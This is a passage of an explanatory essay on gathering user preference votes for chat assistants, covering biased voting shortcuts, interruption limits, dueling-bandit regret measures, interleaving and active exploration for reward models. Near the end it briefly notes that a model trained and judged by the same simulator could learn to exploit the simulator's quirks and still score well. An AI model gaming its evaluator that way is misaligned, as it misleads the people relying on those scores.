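| 30% | 51.4% | 10,000 | 7,000 |
| 50% | 51.0% | 19,600 | 9,800 |

Random clicks weaken the result without favouring either model, but other shortcuts can produce a false winner. Suppose users like two models equally, but 30% of them choose whichever response finishes first, and the new model finishes first 60% of the time. The new model will win 53% of the votes (0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 60%). Collecting more votes would only make the company more confident in the wrong conclusion that users prefer the new model. Making everyone wait for both responses removes this error but takes more of their time.

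Copilot Arena's users seem to have taken a shortcut. They chose the top suggestion 86% of the time, even though the extension placed the models in random order. Chi and colleagues checked whether people were pressing Tab by reflex. Users took a median of six seconds to choose the top suggestion, which the researchers saw as evidence that the choice was not automatic, and nine seconds to choose the bottom one. But six seconds is long enough to read the top suggestion and accept it without looking at the other. Users who chose the bottom suggestion took longer when the two were more alike, as one would expect if they were comparing them, but those who chose the top one showed no such pattern.

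In a later analysis, *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026), a group that included several of the same researchers, excluded most of these votes as suspect. They kept only the cases in which the programmer accepted the second suggestion, reasoning that people may accept the first without seriously inspecting the alternative, whereas someone who accepts the second has probably looked at both.

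A simple model shows why discarding the 86% of votes that went to the top suggestion could help. Suppose some programmers always take the top suggestion, while the rest compare fairly and choose the top one half the time. The top suggestion wins 86% of votes if 72% of programmers never compare, since 0.72 + 0.28/2 = 0.86. With the order randomised, the votes of that 72% are as uninformative as random clicks, so detecting a 52% preference from all the votes would take about 62,500 of them. Every vote for the bottom suggestion comes from someone who compared, so a researcher would need only 4,900 of those, which would mean collecting about 35,000 votes in total.

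Real programmers don't fall into such clear groups. Someone who accepts the top suggestion has at least judged it usable. If people look at the second suggestion mainly when the first is bad, the remaining votes will overrepresent pairs with an obvious failure.

### Skipping, ties and layout

A skip button is an easy way to reduce both the burden and the noise. In the example where 30% of users click at random, the company could show 7,000 comparisons instead of 10,000 if all those users skipped. Some people who would have compared properly will skip too, but the company can still show fewer than 10,000 comparisons unless more than 30% of careful voters skip.

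A button for "about the same" helps in a similar way. Users who can't tell two answers apart but have to choose one can only guess, and guesses dilute the result just as random clicks do. A button for "both are bad" records that neither answer was good, which an ordinary vote leaves out. The iPad user wanted a way to request a new answer or combine the two, and an optional comment box for remarks such as "Both were too similar".

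Programmers using Copilot Arena can reject both suggestions by continuing to type, without an extra click. But the record is the same whether they disliked both suggestions or never looked at them. Chi and colleagues didn't test a version with separate buttons, so the case for skip and tie buttons is based on arithmetic and complaints.

Layout problems should be easier to fix. The iPad user suggested letting people expand each answer to full width. In Copilot Arena's early trials, programmers were more likely to be confused when the top suggestion left out the first line of code and the bottom one included it, so the extension now repeats the line in both. Highlighting is less certain to help. In the experiment by Swoopes and colleagues, colouring similar passages helped some participants get through ten answers but didn't significantly reduce reported workload.

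Another option is to get more preferences out of each question. Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, asked ten reinforcement-learning experts to judge videos of a simulated hopping robot. The experts compared two videos at a time with one tool and two groups of videos with the other. Given 21 minutes with each tool, they gave 86.7% more preferences with the group tool, and 10.8% of those preferences were wrong, compared with 12.8% for the pairwise tool.

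But fewer questions don't necessarily mean less work. The participants found the group tool harder to use, and one of the best performers called it "more cognitively demanding". The tool also depends on people being able to take in a short video at a glance. A chatbot user would have to read and sort many long answers instead, which a cyclist asking about a jacket wouldn't do.

### Limits on how often to ask

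In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much questions burden the user, rather than just count them. They studied AI agents that ask clarifying questions during customer-service tasks, such as which replacement a shopper would accept. Each question counts as one unit of the user's attention, plus up to one more if it is hard to read and up to one more if it wasn't worth asking. An AI judge decides the size of both additions. A clear, necessary question scores about 1, and a confusing, pointless one scores about 3.

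To test this measure, two annotators compared 60 pairs of conversations in which the agents had asked equal numbers of questions. Leaving out ties, they judged the conversation that scored higher on the measure to be more tiring 75% of the time. The penalty for pointless questions was the best predictor. On its own, it predicted the annotators' judgements 73.6% of the time, while the length of the questions did so only 56.7% of the time, not much better than chance.

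This is discouraging for anyone who wants to collect preference data. Under these criteria, a question is worth asking only if the user's task depends on the answer, and the cyclist's ride doesn't depend on their vote. Zhang and colleagues didn't score preference questions, but by their criteria even a short, clear one would be a heavy burden on the user.

They then put a hard limit on the number of questions per task, which they call an interruption budget. Without a limit, agents asked 2.84 questions per session on average. The limits had these effects across eight models:

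| Limit per task | Reduction in attention cost | Share of the benefit of asking that remained |
|---|---|---|
| One question | 73% | 49% |
| Two questions | 52% | 71% |
| Three questions | 36% | 80% |

The agents kept 86% to 94% of their total task score, but that makes the limits look better than they are, because agents could earn much of the score without asking anything. Telling the agents to ask sparingly, with no enforced limit, reduced the attention cost by only 16%. A company that wants to limit interruptions should therefore do it in software. (AI models played the users in this experiment, and the annotators only read the conversations, so nobody experienced the interruptions.)

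Zhang and colleagues also had agents check each proposed question against a record of what the user had already answered. This reduced the demand on the user's attention by a further 13% and lowered the task score only slightly. An assistant that collects preferences could similarly check each comparison before showing it and discard, for instance, pairs of nearly identical answers.

Limiting how often users are asked should harm preference collection less than it harms clarifying questions. Only the shopper knows which replacement they want, but a company can ask almost anyone which of two answers is better. If one person in ten answers, the company has to ask 49,000 people to get 4,900 votes. That is a tiny share of ChatGPT's billion weekly users, but a start-up with 2,000 users would need about two years if it asked each person at most once a month. Choosing more informative pairs can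 reduce the number of votes needed.

Limiting how many comparisons each user sees also makes the data more representative. If an assistant shows a comparison after 1% of messages, someone who sends 100 messages a day sees about one a day, while someone who sends ten a week sees about five a year. Without a limit, the heavy user supplies far more of the votes. Peng and colleagues also found that data from more users produces better reward models, which is another reason to spread the comparisons widely.

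A company can also ask less of its users by having an AI judge compare the answers. Mittal and colleagues tested 13 such judges, all models from 2025 or earlier, against choices that developers had made. The best one agreed with the developer 68% of the time on code completions, 67% on chat answers and 56% on requested edits, counting only cases where the judge picked the same answer in either order. Guessing would give 50%. On a small set of 30 completions, the majority choice of human annotators matched the developer's 83% of the time. In chat, the judges also gave more weight to explanations of the code than developers did. Newer models may do better, but a company would need some votes from real users to check.

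### When to ask

Timing matters too. The iPad user wanted ChatGPT to detect intensive work from the length and frequency of someone's prompts, and to stop showing them comparisons during it. They also objected to a comparison that appeared in a distressing conversation.

The company could instead wait to ask until a task seems finished, for example when the user says thank you. This avoids breaking the user's concentration, but people who got a bad answer often leave without thanking anyone, so the company would mostly collect votes on conversations that had gone well.

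Copilot Arena limits the extra work by asking for a comparison when the programmer has to accept or reject a suggestion anyway. A chat assistant could similarly ask for a vote when a user tells it to try again. The user has already chosen to read a second response, so voting is the only extra work. These votes would overrepresent questions where the first answer failed, so they would be more useful for finding faults than for deciding whether to launch a model.

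### Asking about one response

Asking users to judge a single response spares them the longer wait, the second reading and the conflict between answers. CH-Wang and colleagues say their annotators may not have needed to see two responses. They also suggest letting users highlight the passages they like or dislike, which would give more detailed feedback than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

Their training results make this idea more attractive. They had a model rewrite the passages that annotators disliked, one at a time, and used each pair of successive versions as a preference pair. On a scale based on human comparisons, a small model trained on these pairs scored 1634, while one trained on ordinary choices between two responses scored 1465. With that gap, the first model would win about 73% of direct comparisons. The estimate is rough, since the 95% interval for the gap runs from 4 to 247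 points. The annotators had also read both responses before marking them, so the experiment doesn't show that people would mark a single response as carefully.

Frik, Bernd, Karami and Tahaei, in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, examined how to ask about one response without annoying people. They first reviewed 40 products with generative AI features and found that 32 asked users for feedback. Twenty-four specialists at eBay then assessed some of the feedback tools, and 13 eBay users tried a prototype. Tapping the prototype's thumbs up or thumbs down opens a form where the user can pick from a list of common problems, write a comment, or just send the vote.

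Making the details optional avoids losing votes, because people who think they have to explain a thumbs down may close the form without sending anything. Most participants liked having a list of problems to choose from, because it was quick and suggested that someone would read the feedback. They preferred short labels such as "Technical problem" to full sentences.

Participants mostly preferred thumbs to the alternatives. One said that a five-star scale had "too many shades of gray". Everyone noticed the thumbs when they were below the response, but some missed them when they were on top of an image. Many existing products hide the buttons until the user hovers over the response or presses and holds it. Participants disagreed about whether they were rating the latest response or the whole feature, so the label needs to make clear which one is being rated.

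Some participants who had to report something serious, such as harmful content, passed over the thumbs buttons and looked for a separate way to report it. The prototype gave people six seconds to take back a vote, in case they had sent it in anger. Many didn't notice the undo link until a researcher pointed it out, and some wanted more time.

Specialists at eBay objected to requests that offer the user nothing, such as "your feedback will help improve the model". ChatGPT's comparison screen has used much the same wording. Frik and colleagues recommend mentioning a benefit to the user, such as better recommendations. Promising this would be honest only if the feedback changed what that user sees. A vote that helps train a model for everyone may not noticeably affect the person who cast it.

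The study is better evidence about confusing forms than about burden. The participants, all aged 36 or over, imagined a problem with an eBay feature and talked through how they would report it, so they weren't in the middle of their own work. Nobody measured how many people would use the form in practice or how long it would take. eBay also funded the work, employs two of the four researchers and plans to use a version of the prototype.

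Asking users to rate only one response also has a drawback for the company, because no single user judges both answers. The company can make up for this by collecting many more ratings in an A/B test, or it can show both answers to a few users and accept that they will have more to read.

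## Regret: measuring what exploration costs users

To choose between an A/B test and a side-by-side comparison, a company needs to know how much regret each one causes. Regret here is the value users lose by not getting the best answer available, whether or not they feel the loss. For example, a cyclist who gets a poor answer about the ride to Ocean Beach has lost something even if they never find out that a better answer existed.

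### Dueling bandits

The mathematics comes from research on search engines. In *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*, Yue and Joachims (2009) wanted a search engine to learn from its users which ranking method was best, without showing them clearly bad results for long. In this field, a bandit is an option of unknown value, named after the slot machine, or one-armed bandit, whose payout a gambler can learn only by playing.

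In an ordinary bandit problem, the system tries one option and observes a number, such as the revenue from an advert. A search engine has no such number. Clicks are a poor measure of quality because people tend to click on whatever is at the top, and nobody can put an exact value on a page of results. But users can reveal which of two rankings they prefer. In the dueling bandit problem, the system therefore picks two options in each round, learns only which one the user preferred, and uses that to choose the next pair. It stops exploring by picking the same option twice.

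Yue and Joachims tested their approach on simulated users. They used Microsoft web search data in which each page had a relevance label, and a formula based on the labels determined how likely a simulated user was to prefer each ranking. They described this as a first step towards experiments with real people.

### Interleaving

A search engine can run a duel between two rankings without giving users more to read. It merges the rankings into a single list, which is called interleaving, and records which ranking's results people choose. *Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes how Airbnb does this with places to stay.

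Suppose the current method ranks five homes as a, b, c, d, e, and a new method ranks them b, c, a, f, g. A coin toss decides which method goes first in each pair, and the current method wins the toss. Airbnb takes the top home from each list, so a and b come first. The next unused home on both lists is c, so it appears once and neither method gets credit for it. The next pair is d and f, so the guest sees a, b, c, d, f. If the guest books f, the new method gets the credit.

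Airbnb needs a fast method because most of its users travel only about twice a year and may search for days before booking. Interleaving needed about one-fiftieth of the traffic of an A/B test for similar statistical power. As a check, Airbnb tried a method that moved a random home to the top of the list. Interleaving detected the damage with one day's data from a fraction of users, while an A/B test took weeks to reach a conclusion. *Debiased Balanced Interleaving at Amazon Search* reports that interleaving was 60 times as sensitive as A/B testing in ten online experiments.

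Interleaving doesn't work for an ordinary chat answer because the sentences depend on each other, whereas an Airbnb guest can book one home and ignore the rest of the list. If an assistant alternated sentences from two answers, it might tell the cyclist to take a jacket and then say that they won't need one. The cyclist also couldn't show which answer they preferred by choosing a sentence. Even at Airbnb, interleaving can give misleading results when a method designs the list as a whole, for instance to offer variety, because merging breaks up the design. An assistant could interleave answers that are lists, such as five cafés near the beach.

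In all other cases, the system has to show the user two whole answers. The usual formulas for regret don't count the effort of reading the second answer, because researchers developed them for search, where a comparison gave the user nothing extra to read.

### Average regret and weak regret

Let *f*\* be the value of the best response available, and let *f*<sub>1</sub> and *f*<sub>2</sub> be the values of the two responses shown. Verma, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Dueling Bandits*, give the two common measures of regret for a single round:

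$$\text{average regret} = f^* - \frac{f_1+f_2}{2}$$

$$\text{weak regret} = f^* - \max(f_1, f_2)$$

Average regret is zero only if both responses are the best, and weak regret is zero if either is. Adding up the rounds gives the total, or cumulative, regret. (Many papers call average regret "strong regret".)

Suppose a company has three policies, A, B and C, whose answers are worth 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5 on a scale from useless (0) to perfect (1). Showing a user answers from A and B gives an average regret of 0.05, because their mean value is 0.75, and a weak regret of zero, because the user sees A's answer. Showing B and C gives an average regret of 0.2 and a weak regret of 0.1. Showing A's answer twice gives zero regret by both measures, but the company learns nothing about which policy is better.

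A company can't calculate regret while it is exploring, because it would need to know how good each policy is, which is what it is exploring to find out. Regret is mainly a tool for researchers, who prove bounds on it or measure it in simulations where they set the users' preferences. A company can estimate regret afterwards, once it has a good idea of which policy was best.

Nobody observes the values directly, so Yue and Joachims measured regret in votes. For each option shown, they took the share of users who would prefer the best option to it and subtracted one half. If 75% of users prefer A to B, the regret from showing the two is 0 for A and 0.25 for B. Saha and Gopalan (2020), in *Regret Minimization in Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits*, proved that when choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, regret measured in votes and in scores agrees up to constant factors. A system that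 does well on one measure will do well on the other in the long run, but a company can't work out from the votes alone how much better off users would have been with the best option.

### What the user loses

Neither measure says how the user chooses, although what they lose depends on it. Suppose users take the worse of A and B a quarter of the time. B is worth 0.1 less than A, so the expected loss is 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.025. More generally, if the user takes the worse response with probability *p*, then

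$$\text{expected loss} = f^* - \max(f_1,f_2) + p\,\bigl|f_1-f_2\bigr|$$

Setting *p* to zero gives weak regret, which assumes that users always recognise the better answer, and setting it to one half gives average regret, which assumes that they choose no better than chance. If something attractive about B misleads 60% of users into choosing it, the loss from showing A and B is 0.06, which is higher than under either measure.

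People should make fewer mistakes when the answers differ more. If users choose A over B by three to one, and Bradley–Terry scores are proportional to the values in the example, they will choose B over C by nine to one and A over C by 27 to one. The table uses these odds and adds an invented penalty of 0.03 for reading and comparing a second answer.

| What the user sees | Average regret | Weak regret | Expected loss | Expected loss plus reading |
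|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C | 0.15 | 0 | 0.011 | 0.041 |
| A and B | 0.05 | 0 | 0.025 | 0.055 |
| B alone | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| B and C | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.15 |

By average regret, showing A and C is three times as costly as showing A and B. But these users lose less than half as much from A and C, because hardly anyone falls for C. (The company also learns less, since it could have predicted most of the votes.)

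Under weak regret alone, a user who sees A and B is as well off as one who sees only A, and a user who sees B and C is as well off as one who sees only B. Counting the burden of reading a second answer breaks both ties in favor of the single answer. Showing A and B is still better than showing B alone, because reading a second answer is a smaller burden than missing out on A.

Counting the effort of reading a second answer also changes how side-by-side comparisons rank against A/B tests. In an evenly split A/B test, half the users see only B and lose 0.1, and the other half see only A and lose nothing. The average loss is 0.05 per user, and reading adds nothing to it because each user sees one answer. In a side-by-side comparison of A and B, the loss per user is 0.025 without the reading effort, half that of the A/B test, but 0.055 with it, slightly more than the A/B test.

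The company also has to consider how many users each method needs. If 75% of users prefer A, about 31 comparisons would give it an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a total loss to users of 1.7. If an A/B test needed 50 times as many users, as at Airbnb, the total loss would be about 78. The ratio could be much smaller for a chat assistant, because bookings are unusually rare. In this example, however, the A/B test has the lower total loss only if it needs less than 1.1 times as many users.

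When one option is only slightly better than the other, regret is a small part of what users lose in a side-by-side comparison. If B were worth 0.79, each user would lose about 0.035 in a side-by-side comparison, including 0.03 from reading, and 0.005 in an A/B test. A company that tracked only regret would greatly underestimate the burden of its side-by-side comparisons.

### What low regret promises

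Regret also includes what users lose when a company doesn't explore. If the company already uses B and never tries A, its users lose 0.1 on every question, or 1,000 over 10,000 questions. If it compares A and B on the first 100 questions, users lose about 5.5 in total, including the effort of reading the comparisons, and nothing more once the company switches to A.

Researchers usually look for methods with sublinear regret, meaning that total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. For example, if the total after *T* rounds is the square root of *T*, it is 10 after 100 rounds and 100 after 10,000, so the average loss per round falls from 0.1 to 0.01. The improvement can be slow. Yue and Joachims proved an upper limit on total regret that grows as *T*<sup>3/4</sup>, so the limit on the average halves only when the number of rounds increases sixteenfold.

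A system with sublinear regret may never stop showing worse options, so Verma and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they write that it will eventually find the best option and show only that one. For example, a system that showed C alone on questions 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on forever would have sublinear regret, because the bad answers become rarer. After 10,000 questions, 100 users would have lost 0.3 each, but the average loss would be only 0.003. Sublinear regret doesn't protect any particular user, and it allows early users to do much worse than later ones.

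Sublinear weak regret is an even weaker guarantee for someone using a chatbot. An assistant that showed A and C to every user forever would have no weak regret, but users would have to keep reading second answers long after the company had learned which was better. At a burden of 0.03 each, 10,000 comparisons would add up to 300. *Dueling Bandits with Weak Regret* (Chen and Frazier, 2017) presents a method that shows two different options in every round, yet its expected total weak regret stays below a fixed limit however long it runs.

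Low regret also doesn't mean the answers are good, because the formulas compare what users saw only with the best option the company had. If its three policies were worth 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, always showing the first would have zero regret but leave most users dissatisfied.

### When no single answer is best

The best policy overall may be the wrong one for some questions. Suppose 20% of cyclists plan to swim at Ocean Beach. They value B's long answer, which warns about rip currents, at 0.9 and A's short one at 0.6. The other 80% value A's answer at 0.85 and B's at 0.65. On average, A is still worth 0.8 and B 0.7.

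If the company measures regret against the best single policy, always showing A produces no regret. But if it measures regret against the best answer for each cyclist, the swimmers lose 0.3 each, which averages 0.06 over everyone. Saha and Gopalan use this stricter kind of comparison, where the best option can change with the situation, or context. It suits a chat assistant better, because an answer that is excellent for one prompt may be useless for another. However, the assistant has to identify the context, and if the prompt doesn't mention swimming, it may have to ask.

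Sometimes there isn't a best option even on average. Suppose a company can answer in a brief, a detailed or a friendly style, and its users fall into three equal groups:

- The first group likes brief answers most, then detailed, then friendly.
- The second likes detailed answers most, then friendly, then brief.
- The third likes friendly answers most, then brief, then detailed.

If two-thirds of users prefer brief answers to detailed ones, two-thirds prefer detailed to friendly, and two-thirds prefer friendly to brief, no set of scores can reproduce this cycle. *f*\* is then undefined, and the formulas for average and weak regret cannot be applied.

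Saha and Krishnamurthy (2021), in *Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits under Realizability*, proposed best-response regret, which still works in such cases. It compares the system with a hypothetical rival who knows what users prefer and how often the system shows each style, but not which style it will show next. The rival picks the style that would do best against the system, and the regret is the rival's expected lead in votes. If the system always gives brief answers, the rival gives friendly ones and wins by two votes to one, a lead of one-third of the votes. If the system chooses among the three styles at random with equal odds, no style gives the rival an expected lead, so the regret is zero.

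Best-response regret is a demanding standard because the rival can change its choice every round. Saha and Krishnamurthy showed that limiting it also limits regret against any fixed choice. They also noted that a system can't achieve sublinear best-response regret in general unless the set of preference patterns it considers includes the true one.

The random mixture has zero best-response regret, but it gives each user their favourite style only a third of the time. If the company can learn which style each person likes, it should use that style. Best-response regret is more useful when the company can't tell the groups apart and has to choose one rule for everyone.

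### Which measure suits a chat assistant

Weak regret suits comparisons where people read both answers, can recognise the better one and aren't harmed by the other. Chen and Frazier give the example of a food delivery app, where a user loses nothing as long as their favourite restaurant is among the suggestions. The closest equivalent in a chat assistant is probably a matter of taste, such as two drafts of a birthday message, where the user can send the one they like. Even then, the company should add the effort of reading both drafts to its measure of regret.

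Average regret is safer for questions where users can't judge the answers. On a tax question, for instance, users lose the average regret if they guess, and more if most of them pick the worse answer. A company can estimate *p* by having experts judge a sample of pairs and counting how often users chose the worse answer. It can then use that estimate in the formula instead of assuming that users choose perfectly or at random.

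Average regret is also the right measure for users who don't read both answers. If someone always takes the answer on the left, and the company places the two at random, their expected loss equals the average regret, though they avoid the effort of reading both. Many programmers using Copilot Arena seem to have taken a similar shortcut.

Neither measure works when an answer does harm even if the user rejects it. Suppose a user asks for a hint to a crossword clue, and one of two responses gives away the solution. The user can vote for the other response but has already seen the solution. Hilgendorf (2018), in *Duelling Bandits with Weak Regret in Adversarial Environments*, recommends weak regret only when the worse option does no significant damage to the pair. If one bad answer can spoil both, the company should count the loss from the worse answer, which is 0.1 for A and B and 0.3 for A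 and C. The same applies to an AI agent that carries out two plans before asking which result the user prefers, because choosing one plan doesn't restore a file that the other deleted.

A company that shows B alone in an A/B test doesn't have to estimate *p*, because users have nothing to choose between. They lose 0.1 whether or not they can tell that the answer is poor. But users who are shown only a bad answer have no better one to choose, whereas someone who sees A and C will usually notice that C is worse.

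### Where the assumptions fail

Yue, Broder and colleagues introduced weak regret in *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*. They assumed that the options have a fixed order from best to worse, that the chance of one beating another never changes, and that each round's outcome is independent of the others. They had in mind a company installing a search engine for its staff and choosing among a few ranking methods. A chat assistant fits these assumptions less well.

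**The best response may not stay best.** A packing list that suits cyclists in January may be wrong in July. Companies also replace their models often, and a system that needs a year to find the best policy may never reach the period of low regret that the theory predicts if its model is replaced every few months. Hilgendorf studied a version of the problem in which preferences can change arbitrarily from one round to the next. Regret is then measured against the single option that would have done best over the whole period. This standard is easier to meet than it sounds, because an assistant that always recommends a jacket might be the best fixed choice over a winter and still give bad advice on every dry day.

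Users' choices may not reflect an answer's value to them, because people make mistakes and judge an answer differently depending on what they see beside it. Airbnb tested a ranking method meant to serve a second goal without reducing bookings. When guests saw the new ranking on its own in an A/B test, bookings did not clearly change. When Airbnb interleaved it with the old ranking, the new method clearly lost, because the old method's homes looked more attractive beside the alternatives. Across 29 pairs of tests, Zhang and colleagues at Airbnb found that interleaving and A/B testing pointed in the same direction 82% of the time.

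A chat assistant could easily have the same problem. A short answer may satisfy a cyclist who sees nothing else, but seem to lack detail beside a long one. The cyclist's vote for the long answer would then suggest that users who get the short one are worse off, even if those users have no complaint. A company that plans to show one answer after launch should use an A/B test to check any result it gets from showing two.

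**Rounds may not be independent.** The answer a user picks becomes part of the context for the next one. If they pick a mistaken route to the beach, the assistant may build the rest of the plan on it, so one choice can spoil ten later answers. Votes from the same person also tend to resemble each other. Airbnb reduces this problem by counting each guest once, for whichever method won more of their choices, instead of counting individual bookings. A chat company could do the same, so that 50 votes from one user don't count as 50 independent pieces of evidence.

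**Users may leave.** The formulas count losses only in rounds that take place, so they miss what people lose by giving up on the assistant. Suppose a cyclist gets one answer from C, loses 0.3 and never comes back. If they would have asked 20 more questions, each with an answer worth 0.1 more to them than a web search, they lose another 2 that the company never counts. Driving users away could even make the total regret look smaller. The users who stay probably minded the bad answers least, which would bias later votes. A company should track what share of people stop using the assistant after seeing a comparison or a trial version, and compare it with the share among similar people who saw neither.

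### Regret as a model of preferences

*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses "regret" in a different sense, to explain how people form preferences. Suppose an annotator compares two half-finished solutions to a maths problem. A reward for correct answers would give both zero so far, but the annotator may still prefer one because they can see where it is heading and how it compares with what the model could have done instead.

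Kim and colleagues' training method, Regret-based Preference Optimization (RePO), includes regret in the formula that predicts people's choices. Instead of a reward, each step gets a score, which is lower the further the step's expected result falls short of the best the model could have achieved at that point. They report consistent gains on tests of mathematical reasoning and on datasets of human preferences, and they note that their use of "regret" differs from the usual one.

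In RePO, regret helps explain why an annotator preferred one piece of reasoning to another. In a dueling bandit problem, regret is what users lose because of what the company showed them. A company could train a model with RePO on data from paid annotators without giving any user a worse answer. It could also keep its users' losses low while training on their votes with an ordinary reward model.

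## Choosing which responses to compare and when to ask

A company that picks its comparisons well needs fewer of them, so it interrupts fewer people. The usual method, passive exploration, compares two random responses from the assistant's model. In the version that Dwaracherla and colleagues describe, the system draws again only if the two responses are identical.

Choosing two responses at random can waste a vote. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, gives an example in which a model wrote sixteen answers to a question about whether a comment on water-rich foods was positive or negative. Two of the answers were "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and a vote between them would reveal at most a preference in wording. Another two, "positive" and "Neutral.", disagreed about the sentiment, so a vote between them would be more useful.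 Random selection is as likely to pick the first pair as the second.

A comparison between a good answer and gibberish also wastes a vote, because the company could have predicted the result. But if 10,000 votes have already shown that users split evenly between two styles of birthday message, the company learns almost nothing from the next vote, even though it can't predict which style the user will choose. Comparisons are useful when the company doesn't yet know how users would split.

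An ordinary reward model gives each response a single score with no sign of how reliable that score is, so it can't show which of its predictions are uncertain. Researchers therefore often train an ensemble, a group of reward models that learn from the same votes but start from different random settings. The models tend to agree where past votes have made clear which response people prefer, and to disagree where they haven't.

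### Ways to pick a pair

Suppose the assistant has four candidate answers for the San Francisco cyclist, and four reward models fit the past votes equally well. They give these invented scores:

| Candidate | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Long answer with surf warning | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Poem | −3 | 0 | −3 | 0 | −1.5 |
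| One word | 0 | −3 | 0 | −3 | −1.5 |

If all four are equally likely to come up, random sampling compares the short answer with the long one only one time in six.

Boltzmann exploration picks a response with probability proportional to *e*<sup>score/τ</sup>, where the score is the response's average and τ controls the randomness. When τ is 1, the first pick is the short answer 60% of the time, the long one 36% and each of the others about 2%. This avoids most of the bad answers, but it ignores the number of votes, so it would compare the short and long answers just as often if thousands of votes had already shown which was better.

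An optimistic system ranks each response by the highest score that is still plausible. That score is 3 for the long answer and 2 for the short one, so the system shows the long answer even though its average is lower. If users dislike it, their votes lower its score until the system switches to the short answer. In practice, researchers usually take the estimated score, add a bonus that grows with the uncertainty, and call the total an upper confidence bound.

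Thompson sampling picks one of the plausible reward models at random and shows the response it scores highest, which is the short answer three times in four and the long one otherwise. Double Thompson sampling does this twice to get a pair, drawing again if both responses are the same. In this example it nearly always compares the short answer with the long one, because no model scores the poem or the single word highest.

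The last method, infomax, looks for the most informative vote. Each reward model predicts the probability that the user will choose one response over another, and the system picks the pair for which these predictions vary most:

$$\max_{A,B}\ \operatorname{Var}_k\bigl[P_k(\text{A chosen over B})\bigr]$$

Here *k* runs over the models. For the short and long answers, three models predict that the short one wins 73% of the time and the fourth predicts 27%, a variance of 0.04. For the poem and the single word, the predictions alternate between 5% and 95%, a variance of 0.20. Infomax would therefore show the cyclist the poem and the single word. The vote would resolve a real disagreement between the models, but both answers are ones that every model scores below the alternatives.

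Dwaracherla and colleagues pointed to this weakness and found that double Thompson sampling did better. In their 2024 experiment, Google's small Gemini Nano model wrote 100 candidate responses to each prompt, each method picked two, and a simulator built on the larger Gemini Pro chose between them. Double Thompson sampling needed the fewest choices to reach high performance, and Boltzmann exploration was the best of the methods that ignored uncertainty. However, the experiment updated only the reward model, not the language model, and the finished system answered with whichever of its 100 candidates the reward model scored highest.

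### Google DeepMind's larger experiment

Asghari and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, trained the language model as well. They used a Gemma model with about nine billion parameters and 200,000 training prompts on subjects such as writing, coding and maths. Their method repeats these steps:

1. The language model writes sixteen responses to each of 64 prompts.
2. An ensemble of 100 reward models predicts the outcome of all 120 possible pairs for each prompt, and the system picks the pair with the highest variance.
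3. A simulator chooses one response from each pair.
4. The system adjusts the reward models to fit the 64 new choices, then adjusts the language model. For this it uses the pairs it asked about and other pairs that only the reward model has judged.

The ensemble adds little computation because its 100 members are small networks attached to one large shared model. Together they increase the number of parameters by well under 5%. Each member contains a random part that training never changes, so the members' predictions differ until they have been trained on enough choices to agree.

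Earlier methods that trained continuously in this way improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented this with what they call an affirmative nudge. When the system trains on a response, the strength and direction of the adjustment depend on

$$p-\tfrac{1}{2}+\varepsilon$$

where *p* is the predicted probability that the response beats its rival and ε is the nudge, a small positive number. If *p* is 0.7, the response gets +0.2 without the nudge and its rival gets −0.2. With a nudge of 0.01, they get +0.21 and −0.19, so training encourages responses slightly more than it discourages them. Other researchers had dealt with the collapse by slowing the training down or going back to an earlier version, but both gave worse results.

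The new method needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match what an offline method achieved with 200,000. The offline method collects all its choices on responses from the starting model, then trains a reward model, and finally improves the language model. The tenfold reduction therefore comes from several changes. A version that trained continuously but picked two of the sixteen responses at random also did much better than the offline method, though not as well as the version that picked the pair by variance. Asghari and colleagues say that earlier studies of active exploration reported two- to fivefold reductions.

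The new study chose pairs using essentially the same rule as infomax, which performed worse than double Thompson sampling in 2024. It didn't compare its rule with double Thompson sampling, so a method that avoids pairs like a poem and a single word might do even better.

The study also projects a much larger saving, in which a million choices would do the work of a billion. To get this figure, the researchers fitted a curve to each method's results:

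$$w(n)=1-0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

Here *w* is the win rate against the starting model after *n* choices, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to each method. The experiment had 200,000 training prompts, so the thousandfold saving depends on the offline curve holding for 5,000 times as many choices as anyone tested. I would plan around the tenfold saving and treat the thousandfold one as a guess.

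The experiment used a simulator instead of human raters. The simulator was a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, and its choices were drawn at random with probabilities calculated from its scores using the Bradley–Terry formula. Asghari and colleagues argue that because the simulator is much larger than the model they trained, its choices are complex enough for the results to apply to people. But people may skip questions or favour whichever response is on top, and the simulator does neither. The simulator was also used to judge the finished models, so a model that had learned to exploit its quirks would have scored well.

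The responses sent for comparison were also more random than those used to judge the result. When collecting choices, the model picked each next token (a word or part of a word) from the five most likely, but in the final test it always took the most likely one. For each comparison, the system chose the most disputed pair out of sixteen, which could easily include a bad answer. For instance, one answer to the question about water-rich foods was "Neutral.", which wasn't one of the two options the prompt allowed.

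Asghari and colleagues report win rates on 1,000 separate prompts, but not the quality of the responses shown during learning, so their results can't show how much regret the method would incur with real users. A company that tried it on live traffic would have to measure this itself.

### What the saving is worth in users' time

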